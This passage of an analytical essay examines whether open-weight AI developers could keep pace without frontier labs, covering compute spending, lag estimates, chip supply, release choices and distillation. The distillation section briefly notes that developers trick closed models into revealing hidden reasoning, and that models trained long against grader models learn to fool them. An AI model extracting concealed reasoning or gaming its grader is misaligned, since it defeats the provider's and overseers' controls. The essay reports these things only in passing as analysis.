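Open developers can thus invent methods and improve on each other's work without waiting for a leader. We can't tell how far the leaders have adopted these methods, since they publish little about their training. Most of the inventions make models cheaper to train or run, as one would expect from companies short of chips. These inventions are weaker evidence that open developers would have found new kinds of capability first.

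### Time and direction

Even if open developers could replace everything they get from the leaders, it might take them a long time. Neither Millidge nor Interconnected estimates how long. Sean Cai, a data consultant quoted in Forbes BiH, says that US data lets Chinese developers skip months of work. Building their own industry to supply such data would probably take longer. Mercor, a US supplier that began in 2023, took about three years to reach a reported $1 billion in annualised revenue, even with the world's richest AI companies as customers. A Chinese supplier could copy the business model and might grow faster, but its customers would have less to spend.

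Developers also need to know what to build. The leaders run experiments to find out what their models can't do, then order data to fill the gaps. A follower that buys the same environments doesn't have to build them or repeat the leaders' failed experiments. Without a leader, it would have to work out for itself which skills improve with training and which environments are worth the computing power.

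DeepSeek had GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used to train R1, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but it released R1 four months afterwards. DeepSeek might have developed R1 without o1, since it was already using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics. But we can't tell from this when it would have decided to use enough computing power to do so.

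## The case that computing power sets the pace

A third view is that open models advance about as fast as their developers' computing power allows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues for this view, concluding that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Copying and original research both help open developers, but on this view neither makes up for a large shortage of chips. The effect of a slowdown by frontier leaders would then depend mainly on how it changed the followers' supply of computing power.

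### Three ways to compete with less

The essay considers developers with about a tenth of a leader's computing power. They can copy the leader's methods, use the leader's models (for example, by training on text those models generate), or try to invent better methods and improve their data faster than the leader does. Only the last option could take them past the leader, although a developer that has caught up in the other ways needs a smaller invention to get ahead.

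Epoch AI then asks whether each approach helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Even a very valuable invention can fail to help the poorer developer catch up. Suppose a new algorithm halves the cost of training. If both developers adopt it, the richer one can still train with ten times as much computing power, so the gap is as large as before.

Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent faster than leaders. A shortage of chips does push followers to be efficient, and they can try risky methods that a leader would avoid in a training run costing many times more. But testing whether a method still works in a large model takes a lot of computing power. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs, so the leaders gain most from them. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers earning around $350,000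 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Leaders can also copy open developers and hire researchers from organisations with less computing power. Even if a follower understood a leader's methods on the day of release, its own training run might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

Using the leaders' models is the only approach that clearly favours poorer developers. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

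Epoch AI concludes that the three approaches together narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence is patchy, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change it.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI claims that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but its figures cover periods of different lengths. They are $6.8 billion for Anthropic over the whole year, $180 million for MiniMax over nine months and $192 million for Z.ai over six. If the two Chinese companies spent at the same rate all year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as both together.

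But $2.7 billion of Anthropic's total went to running its models for customers. If we count only research and training, Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai, 22 times as much as MiniMax, and about 7 times as much as the two combined. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, so they are less reliable than the Chinese companies' published accounts.

Less than half of an AI company's research computing power goes into the final training of the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three developers spent on the final training runs of their released models. The rest of the developers' R&D compute spending went to experiments, generating training data, and models they never released. The last column below multiplies Denain and Wu's two figures.

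| Developer and period | Research computing power | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These shares are a rough test of how much followers learn from the leaders. If followers can learn from a leader's success which ideas work, they should be able to skip many experiments and spend more of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, although Denain and Wu think that figure is too low. With three companies and wide margins of error, the test is inconclusive, but it suggests that followers still do a great deal of exploration themselves, even if some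 of it is working out how to reproduce what a leader has done.

The gap in spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

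Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing power for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan (about $315 million) on research and development in the same six months, including salaries, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Anthropic's figure was therefore at least 18 times Z.ai's, up from 11 times in 2025.

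MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $117 million and an adjusted loss of $293 million for the half-year, so it spent roughly $410 million in total. Anthropic's bill for computing power alone was more than 20 times that.

MiniMax and Z.ai are only two of the companies that release open models. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish financial accounts, and Alibaba can pay for its models out of a much larger business. The difference is also smaller between individual models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have fallen further behind the best closed ones in training computing power, but not very far. It estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

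### Why the lag is only months

The gap between open models and the leaders hasn't grown, although Lambert expected it to because the leaders can spend so much more. Lambert suggests that scaling laws may explain why. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's computing power therefore stays about the same number of points behind, however much both have.

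We can also work out how long a lag to expect. If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, and both budgets grow by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present budget after

lag in years = log *k* / log *g*

For a tenfold gap, this gives a lag of 20 months at Anthropic's fourfold growth and 25 months at OpenAI's threefold growth. The measured lag is only about four to seven months. With fourfold growth, a leader's computing budget doubles in six months, so a follower six months behind performs as if it had half the leader's computing power. That is five times what it actually has, so something else must make up the difference.

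That is close to Epoch AI's guess that followers can shrink the gap several-fold, but the calculation is crude. It treats all spending as if it went into better models. It also leaves out algorithmic improvements that both sides use, which shorten the expected lag and leave followers with less to make up. The estimate of 13 months from computing power alone, which 80,000 Hours cites, is well below 20 months. The calculation also doesn't show whether followers make up the difference by using the leaders' outputs, copying methods or inventing their own.

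Some recent evidence doesn't fit well with the view that computing power sets the pace. SemiAnalysis found that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era, yet the gap in computing power has not been shrinking. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek*, early assessments put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 but below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

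So SemiAnalysis was strictly right, but K3 came closer than many people expected. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind concluded that a small company with good judgement can make a near-frontier model cheaply, even if it can't afford to run that model for many customers. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, also gave most of the credit to Moonshot's researchers. But he added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If so, Moonshot may have had more computing power than outsiders assumed.

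Z.ai's experience supports both sides. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that the company improved GLM-5.3 at coding and long-running tasks through post-training alone, without a new base model. But Z.ai also says that a shortage of computing power limits its growth and makes its service worse at busy times.

### Would followers have the chips without the leaders?

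Even if open developers' progress depends mainly on computing power, they may depend on the leaders for that power. The success of ChatGPT and its successors persuaded investors to spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and other developers can use some of this capacity. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the boom. It estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI developers within Google and Meta, it probably used less than half.

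ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that MiniMax owns no training clusters, so it has to rent them. It is fairly safe to infer that MiniMax would have found much less to rent if the leaders' products had failed.

The leaders also compete with followers for these chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than spending by Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips can process grows three to four times a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record capital spending of nearly $700 billion would not meet demand.

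Scarce computing power is expensive even for Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5 billion in one quarter on capacity rented at short notice, which costs it significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Small developers that rent probably face high prices too, although their contracts aren't public.

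A slowdown might therefore help followers by freeing chips. How quickly chips become available depends partly on the leaders' contracts. Anthropic's commitments had reached about $895 billion by November 2026, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Tom's Hardware reports that the terms vary widely. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon more than $100 billion each over seven to ten years whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is much easier to leave because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

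If Anthropic cancelled that contract, the effect on the rental market could be large. One month's payment is about ten times what Z.ai spent on all its research and development in half a year. Job advertisements analysed by Epoch AI suggest that Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so they would know how to use the freed capacity. But the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to them, so open developers in the United States and Europe would find it easier to benefit.

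If Anthropic stopped training new models, it might also keep the chips. It says customers want more computing power than it has, and in the first half of 2026 it used at most 27% of its computing power to serve paying customers. It could use the chips freed from training to sell more access to its existing models. A slowdown in research would therefore free far fewer chips for others than a fall in customer demand would.

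Over several years, the effect on investment could matter more. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that the company's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Anthropic's planned spending also far exceeds its profits, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it could exceed what the company can raise by itself, but that finance probably won't be the immediate obstacle. If a slower frontier made investors doubt that the revenue would come, they would pay for fewer data centres. Followers could then have more chips for a year or two and fewer after that. No such slowdown has happened, so this argument rests on incentives rather than observation.

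#### Chinese chips and Chinese money

China is also trying to build its own supply of chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors. Z.ai says it tested its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips. Outsiders haven't confirmed either claim, and neither company has said how much more it might have achieved with Nvidia's hardware.

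US export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to use domestic chips, and that reason would remain if the leaders slowed down. Domestic chips are therefore the part of the followers' supply that depends least on the leaders' commercial success. Epoch AI doubts that they will narrow the overall gap much within two or three years, because Chinese manufacturers can't expand production fast enough, but it is less certain about the longer run.

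It is harder to tell how the frontier leaders affect their followers' funding. Zhipu and MiniMax raised about $560 million and $620 million, respectively, when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. China Innovation Watch warned that Chinese start-ups would struggle to get good terms once the big American AI companies listed too, because investors will put only so much money into unprofitable AI companies. If so, a leader's failure to raise money could leave more for its followers.

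But investors can also see from the leaders' success that the business can make money. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so investors who value the Chinese companies highly are betting on growth. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) in June after it released GLM-5.2, then fell by nearly half. The timing of the rise suggests that investors were reacting to Z.ai's own model. We can't tell whether they would have paid nearly as much if Anthropic hadn't already shown that companies will spend billions on models that write code.

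This market probably depends less on the leaders now than it did when they were helping to create it. Z.ai's subscriptions and other recurring sales were running at $1.6 billion a year by the end of August, and those customers would still need a model if the leaders stopped improving theirs. Z.ai might even keep more of them, since the leaders would no longer be releasing better models to draw them away.

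### Who decides to release the weights

A company with enough computing power to build a strong model still has to choose whether to publish it. Meta, whose Llama models once led the open field, has moved away from openness. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta later discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model. By April 2026, it was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed and eventually release open versions.

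Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Epoch AI saw signs in early 2026 that the company was moving further towards closed releases. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Baidu's chief executive, by contrast, had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models before the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Baidu cited DeepSeek's success with R1 as a reason.

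Such decisions can change the lag between open and closed models even when nobody's technical ability has changed. Estimating how fast followers would advance without the leaders is therefore only part of estimating how fast open models would advance.

Developers have several reasons to publish their models. Meinhardt and colleagues mention credibility among other researchers and pressure from competitors that already publish. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says China benefits because open models let its factories, logistics companies and robot makers use AI cheaply. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and so has an interest in the matter, thinks Chinese companies publish because they lack the computing power to serve many customers themselves and because hardly anyone would pay for their models while better ones exist.

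Ball's explanation implies that a slowdown by the leaders might lead to fewer open releases, even if the followers became just as capable. If Moonshot or Z.ai had one of the best models in the world, people would pay for it, and the company would have more reason to keep the weights private. Z.ai already earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from running its models for customers in the cloud. The industrial benefits that the Commission describes would still favour openness, and the Chinese government might insist on it. There is no direct evidence on which of these pressures would be stronger.

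Sometimes the leaders publish open-weight models themselves. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google builds its Gemma models with research from its closed Gemini models. These releases add capability to open models directly, so followers don't need to copy it or find the chips to train it again. Followers can also build on such releases, as many Chinese developers did with Meta's Llama models and architecture before they trained strong models of their own.

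Another such release from a leader would raise the level of open models only if it beat what Chinese developers had already published. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On a separate index of ten tests, only three models on the same list beat it, so by that measure it was one of the best open models in the world. By August 2026, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the top five.

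## What training on leaders' outputs adds

Epoch AI guesses that followers need several times less computing power if they use the leaders' models. This guess is based on a handful of experiments, mostly on small models, in which weaker models improved a lot, at very little cost, when trained on text from stronger ones. It is less clear how much this helps the best open models, because they go through much more training after the imitation stage, and the text they imitate may not have to come from a leader.

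### Where the text enters training

Developers can use another model's text at several stages of training. The first is mid-training, the last part of pre-training, when they add worked solutions and other carefully chosen text to the web pages and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and uses examples that pair a prompt with a good answer. Lambert's August 2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* treats the two stages as one because both can give a model its first habits of reasoning.

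An SFT set contains about a million prompts. Lambert says good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers. The developer sends the prompts to the stronger model and collects what it writes, including its reasoning if possible. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to learn from without the reasoning. The leaders normally hide it or show only a summary, so the developer has to trick the model into writing it out. The trained model also picks up the stronger model's mannerisms, which Lambert says is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

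After obtaining this first set, the developer uses its own model to generate many more answers, trains on the best ones, and then moves on to reinforcement learning. Lambert describes the remaining work as long and strenuous for anyone who wants a model as good as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

A stronger model can also grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in August that distillation now happens at this stage and is becoming more important. Lambert disagreed, saying that Chinese developers couldn't afford to use a model like Claude Fable 5 this way and that model graders are too messy to bring a big improvement.

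The numbers mostly support Lambert. We calculate from the settings in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 of its exchanges with Claude for grading, Claude could have graded less than 3% of that number.

But a developer can use a small set of grades to train its own grader. For R1, DeepSeek trained a model to judge how helpful an answer was, using 66,000 pairs of answers, each compared four times by DeepSeek-V3. By that standard, 150,000 grades from Claude isn't tiny, and Lambert himself thinks DeepSeek may have wanted them to start off an internal model.

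The example also shows that DeepSeek could do this job with its own model. For mathematics and code, it checked answers with simple programs instead of model graders, because a model that trains against a grader model for long enough tends to learn how to fool it.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning works because a model's own attempts show which of its behaviors lead to correct answers. A leader's perfect solution contains none of the follower's typical mistakes, so training on it gives the follower no practice in avoiding them.

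Imitation has a related weakness called exposure bias. In training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that none of its training examples covered, which can lead to more mistakes on a long task.

As Lambert pointed out in Interconnects in February 2026, followers therefore have to generate the attempts themselves, which is the expensive part. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less of it a developer can copy from a leader. Good examples can still make this stage much cheaper by helping the model solve hard problems occasionally.

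### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with guidance from a teacher:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to choose that token at that point. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. Each token gets an advantage, *A* = log(*p*ₜₑₐcₕₑᵣ / *p*ₛₜᵤdₑₙₜ), where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the token.
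4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 30% and the teacher would give it 90%. The advantage is about 1.1, so the student learns to choose that token more often. If the student instead gives it 20% and the teacher 1%, the advantage is about −3.

In GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which depends on whether the whole answer was right. On-policy distillation scores each token separately, so the student learns more from each attempt. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese company Xiaomi. On software engineering tasks, the student came close to its teacher's level after about 30,000 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on several subjects at once took 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each subject to reach a similar level.

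Followers can't normally use a leader's model as the teacher here. They would need the probabilities it gives to tokens that their own model wrote, and Interconnects notes that the leaders' paid services don't expose the right information. The two models should also use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, or the probabilities will refer to different choices. The teachers in *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), for example, share their student's tokenizer. Ma and colleagues also found that training was more stable when teacher and student had been developed from the same model.

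Open developers therefore use their own models as teachers. They train one copy of a model in mathematics, another in coding and so on, then combine the copies' skills in a single student model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers did this, and *UI-MOPD* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. When open developers write about distillation in their technical reports, they often mean this method, which doesn't involve a leader's model.

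How much followers lose by having only the leaders' text seems to depend on the task. Ma and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by ordinary imitation of teachers' text and compared this with on-policy distillation from the same teachers. On one test of following instructions, imitation raised the student's score from 43% to 81%, slightly above its teacher's. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, imitation raised the score from 36% to 46%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 50%, close to the teacher's 51%.

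Software tasks take many steps, so exposure bias could explain the difference. If it does, imitation works least well for the coding and tool use that MiniMax sought from Claude. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which well-tuned imitation did as well as on-policy distillation, so imitation's disadvantage may be small.

### How far a model can get without examples

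DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without showing it any examples of reasoning in post-training. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pre-trained but had not gone through supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. DeepSeek used programs to reward it for a correct result and for separating its reasoning from its final answer, but not for any particular way of reasoning.

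R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero was also hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and did less well at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand examples in a more conversational style, followed by reinforcement learning. A second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the samples combined the best of the model's own answers with material on other subjects. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as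 reasoning.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only two points more than R1-Zero. The examples seem to have made the model's answers more readable and the model more broadly useful, without making it much better at competition mathematics.

This is good evidence that a capable base model can learn to reason without training on a leader's reasoning. But DeepSeek's base model may still have learned from the leaders indirectly, because web text has included chatbots' answers since late 2022. The result is also limited to problems whose answers a program can check. When success is a matter of judgement, as in writing a useful report, a developer has no such simple reward and may gain more from imitating a good model.

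### What small models gain from imitation

DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's answers, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training set had about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compares the results by size, counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
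|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH, competition problems that strong models now solve easily, but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, even the largest student scored more than nine points below R1.

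Epoch AI estimates that matching the gains from distillation would take several times more pre-training on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. This gap suggests that a single test can greatly exaggerate the benefit. A student model can learn to set out a mathematical argument from a few billion tokens, but it can't pick up all the facts stored in a larger model. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from their larger versions, tend to do worse at recalling knowledge. They may still do well overall, since people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

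Epoch AI's essay is probably wrong to say, in a note, that the Qwen students learned from R1's output probabilities. The essay also describes their training set as 800,000 examples, the same number as in DeepSeek's second SFT set, which consists of text. Imitating text alone would be enough to explain the results. This makes the experiment more relevant to the dispute over distillation, because text is all that followers can collect from a closed model.

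R1 is an open-weight model, though, and the dispute is about closed ones. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested closed models as teachers. They fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems. One version learned only from questions and final answers, while others also saw reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For their main experiments, they trained the same model on reasoning from an open teacher, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's answers. The table combines the results:

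| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| An open 7B model's reasoning | about 57% | 15.2% |

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored about 50 points higher when trained on the closed models' reasoning than when trained on final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the improvement was only one to five points. The student may have been too small to learn from the harder reasoning. It scored under 1% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, which suggests that it wasn't setting out its working properly, so part of the large gain may come from learning to do that. The study didn't test worked solutions written by people, which might have taught the student the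 same thing.

The open teacher did about as well as the closed ones. Its full reasoning was available, which gave it an advantage, and the closed teachers were cheaper models, not the leaders' best. Even so, a student of this size could evidently learn school mathematics without a leader's model as its teacher.

Allouah and colleagues also found it hard to stop this kind of learning. Students still gained from summaries of a closed model's reasoning. One defence changes the teacher's wording so that imitating it helps less. It lowered the student's GSM8K score by 23 points when training gave every example equal weight, but by only 5 when training gave more weight to the most useful examples.

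Epoch AI's last piece of evidence is Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The saving in training text may not mean an equal saving in computing power, because generating the synthetic data also uses computing power. Lambert says in Interconnects that generating the data took millions of hours of GPU time, much of it on a US government supercomputer.

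A follower that collects its training text from a leader's model doesn't need the computing power to generate that text. If the leaders cut it off, it could run a strong open model instead, but it would have to find the computing power to do so.

### What the disclosed exchanges were worth

Lambert used the figures in Anthropic's February disclosure to estimate how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. If each of Claude's responses had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies received 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

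The estimate assumes a response length that could easily be too high. A model using software tools on a coding task may send dozens of short messages, and Anthropic might count each as an exchange. But even a tenth of Lambert's estimate would be 15 to 40 billion tokens, about as much as Olmo 3's whole SFT set. Moonshot and MiniMax probably had enough text, so their gains depended on its quality and how well they could use it.

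Training on a leader's outputs is difficult to do well. Lambert says that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A smaller, unexpected model often works better. Two leading open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts (which publishes data for teaching models to reason), have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models. If Chinese developers have the same difficulty, access to a leader's newest model may be worth less to them than its test scores suggest.

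In February, Lambert concluded that distillation was probably not crucial to the Chinese developers' post-training, and that its effect would be hard to express in months. In August, he gave research-level physics as an example of a new field where distillation is likely to help most. US models are far ahead on CritPt, a test of such problems, and a follower could use a frontier model's solutions as its first supervised fine-tuning data. In mathematics, by contrast, many models are now good enough to provide solutions for training.

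A leader's advantage as a teacher therefore lasts only until others have learned the skill. A leader's model can also come out too late to have much influence on an open model, as Lambert says Claude Fable 5 did with GLM-5.2.

This suggests that a slower frontier would affect some skills more than others. Where several open models are already strong, followers could keep training on one another's outputs. They would lose most on skills the leaders hadn't yet developed, because there would be no good examples to copy.

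Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance as reinforcement learning grows. He builds open models and relies on synthetic data, so he has both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the question. His argument is mainly about distillation's share of a model's capability. That share shrinks if reinforcement learning adds more than it used to, but a developer might still lose just as much without distillation.

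### Whether the teacher has to be a leader

Thinking Machines, a US company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used open-weight models as teachers for its first model, Inkling. Inkling, released with open weights in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on text from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It says this step took only a small fraction of the computing power for post-training. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts, and Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests rose throughout.

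Inkling scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on several tests, according to the company's own figures. It scored 54% to Kimi's 51% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of fixing software, and 64% to 51% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Kimi K2.5 scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, when both models could use tools. The comparison isn't exact, because some scores come from each developer's own testing.

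Inkling was still well behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro. The gap may partly reflect Thinking Machines' aims. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on models customers can adapt, not on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

Inkling shows that a developer can make a good model without collecting text from a leader directly, though it may still have learned from one indirectly. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, and some of what Moonshot gained could have passed from Kimi K2.5 to Inkling. But open developers already have the text, so they could still train on it if the leaders slowed down.

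It also isn't unusual for a student to overtake its teacher. When Xiaomi combined several specialised teachers in its MiMo-V2-Flash model, the student beat the relevant teacher on five of seven tests, but never by more than two points. Xiaomi added a reward for correct results in the next version, MiMo-V2.5. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says this frees the student from the limits of any one teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which for a time was better than the larger Claude Opus. He credits much of this to good distillation from Opus.

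The comparison of Chinese developers to water-skiers therefore holds only for those that do nothing but imitate. Imitation gives a model a starting point, and reinforcement learning can then make it more capable than the model it imitated. A follower might overtake a leader this way, but it would need enough computing power for reinforcement learning and would have to improve faster than the leader.

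Microsoft went further than Thinking Machines. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pre-trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed material produced by people. The company says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it used no distillation from other companies' models. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, zrss's notes on the technical report, points out that Microsoft did use self-distillation during reinforcement learning, meaning that the model learned from an earlier version of itself.

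Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, according to the abstract of its technical report (reprinted in New Savanna, 2026). In Thinking Machines' table, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%. If the scores are roughly comparable, Microsoft matched a good open model without training on other companies' outputs, but was some way behind the best open model of the time.

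Nobody has independently confirmed Microsoft's claim about its data. Microsoft can also afford far more chips and expert-written data than followers such as Moonshot or Z.ai, and as a long-standing partner of OpenAI, it may know more than most about how a leader trains its models. If the claim is true, MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a rich developer can do without leaders' outputs, but it doesn't show how long a poorer one would take to do the same.

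### The missing experiment

No developer appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to train a large model twice, with and without leaders' outputs, while keeping everything else the same. The experiments on small models stop after SFT, so the measured gains from a teacher's outputs include skills that a large model might have learned anyway during reinforcement learning. Inkling and MAI-Thinking-1 differ from other models in so many ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of one kind of data.

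The test would have to measure computing power as well as final scores, because the model trained without leaders' outputs might reach the same score after more practice. From the extra computing power it needed, one could estimate how long losing those outputs would delay a developer with a given number of chips.

Some open developers have probably run parts of this test privately, since choosing training data involves trying different teachers. Those that Anthropic has accused have little reason to publish a result showing a large benefit. If Anthropic has kept the exchanges, it could run part of the test itself by fine-tuning an open base model such as DeepSeek-V3-Base on them, fine-tuning a second copy on answers from an open teacher, and putting both through the same reinforcement learning.

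## What followers gain from seeing what works

A follower may have several candidate methods but money to try only one, so it can gain a lot just from learning that a leader's method works.

Suppose a developer thinks a new kind of training has a 20% chance of working. The attempt would cost $30 million, about what MiniMax spent on final training runs in a year, and success would be worth $100 million. The expected return is $20 million, less than the cost, so the developer does not try it. Then a leader shows that it works. If the developer now puts its own chance of success at 80%, the expected return is $80 million and the attempt is worth making, even though the developer has learned nothing about how to do it.

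An announcement often narrows the search too. If five methods look equally plausible and only one works, a developer that tries them in random order needs three attempts on average. A leader that names the right method saves the developer two of those attempts. Published scores also help a follower persist after poor first results, because it knows that the method can do better and that the problem is probably in its own version.

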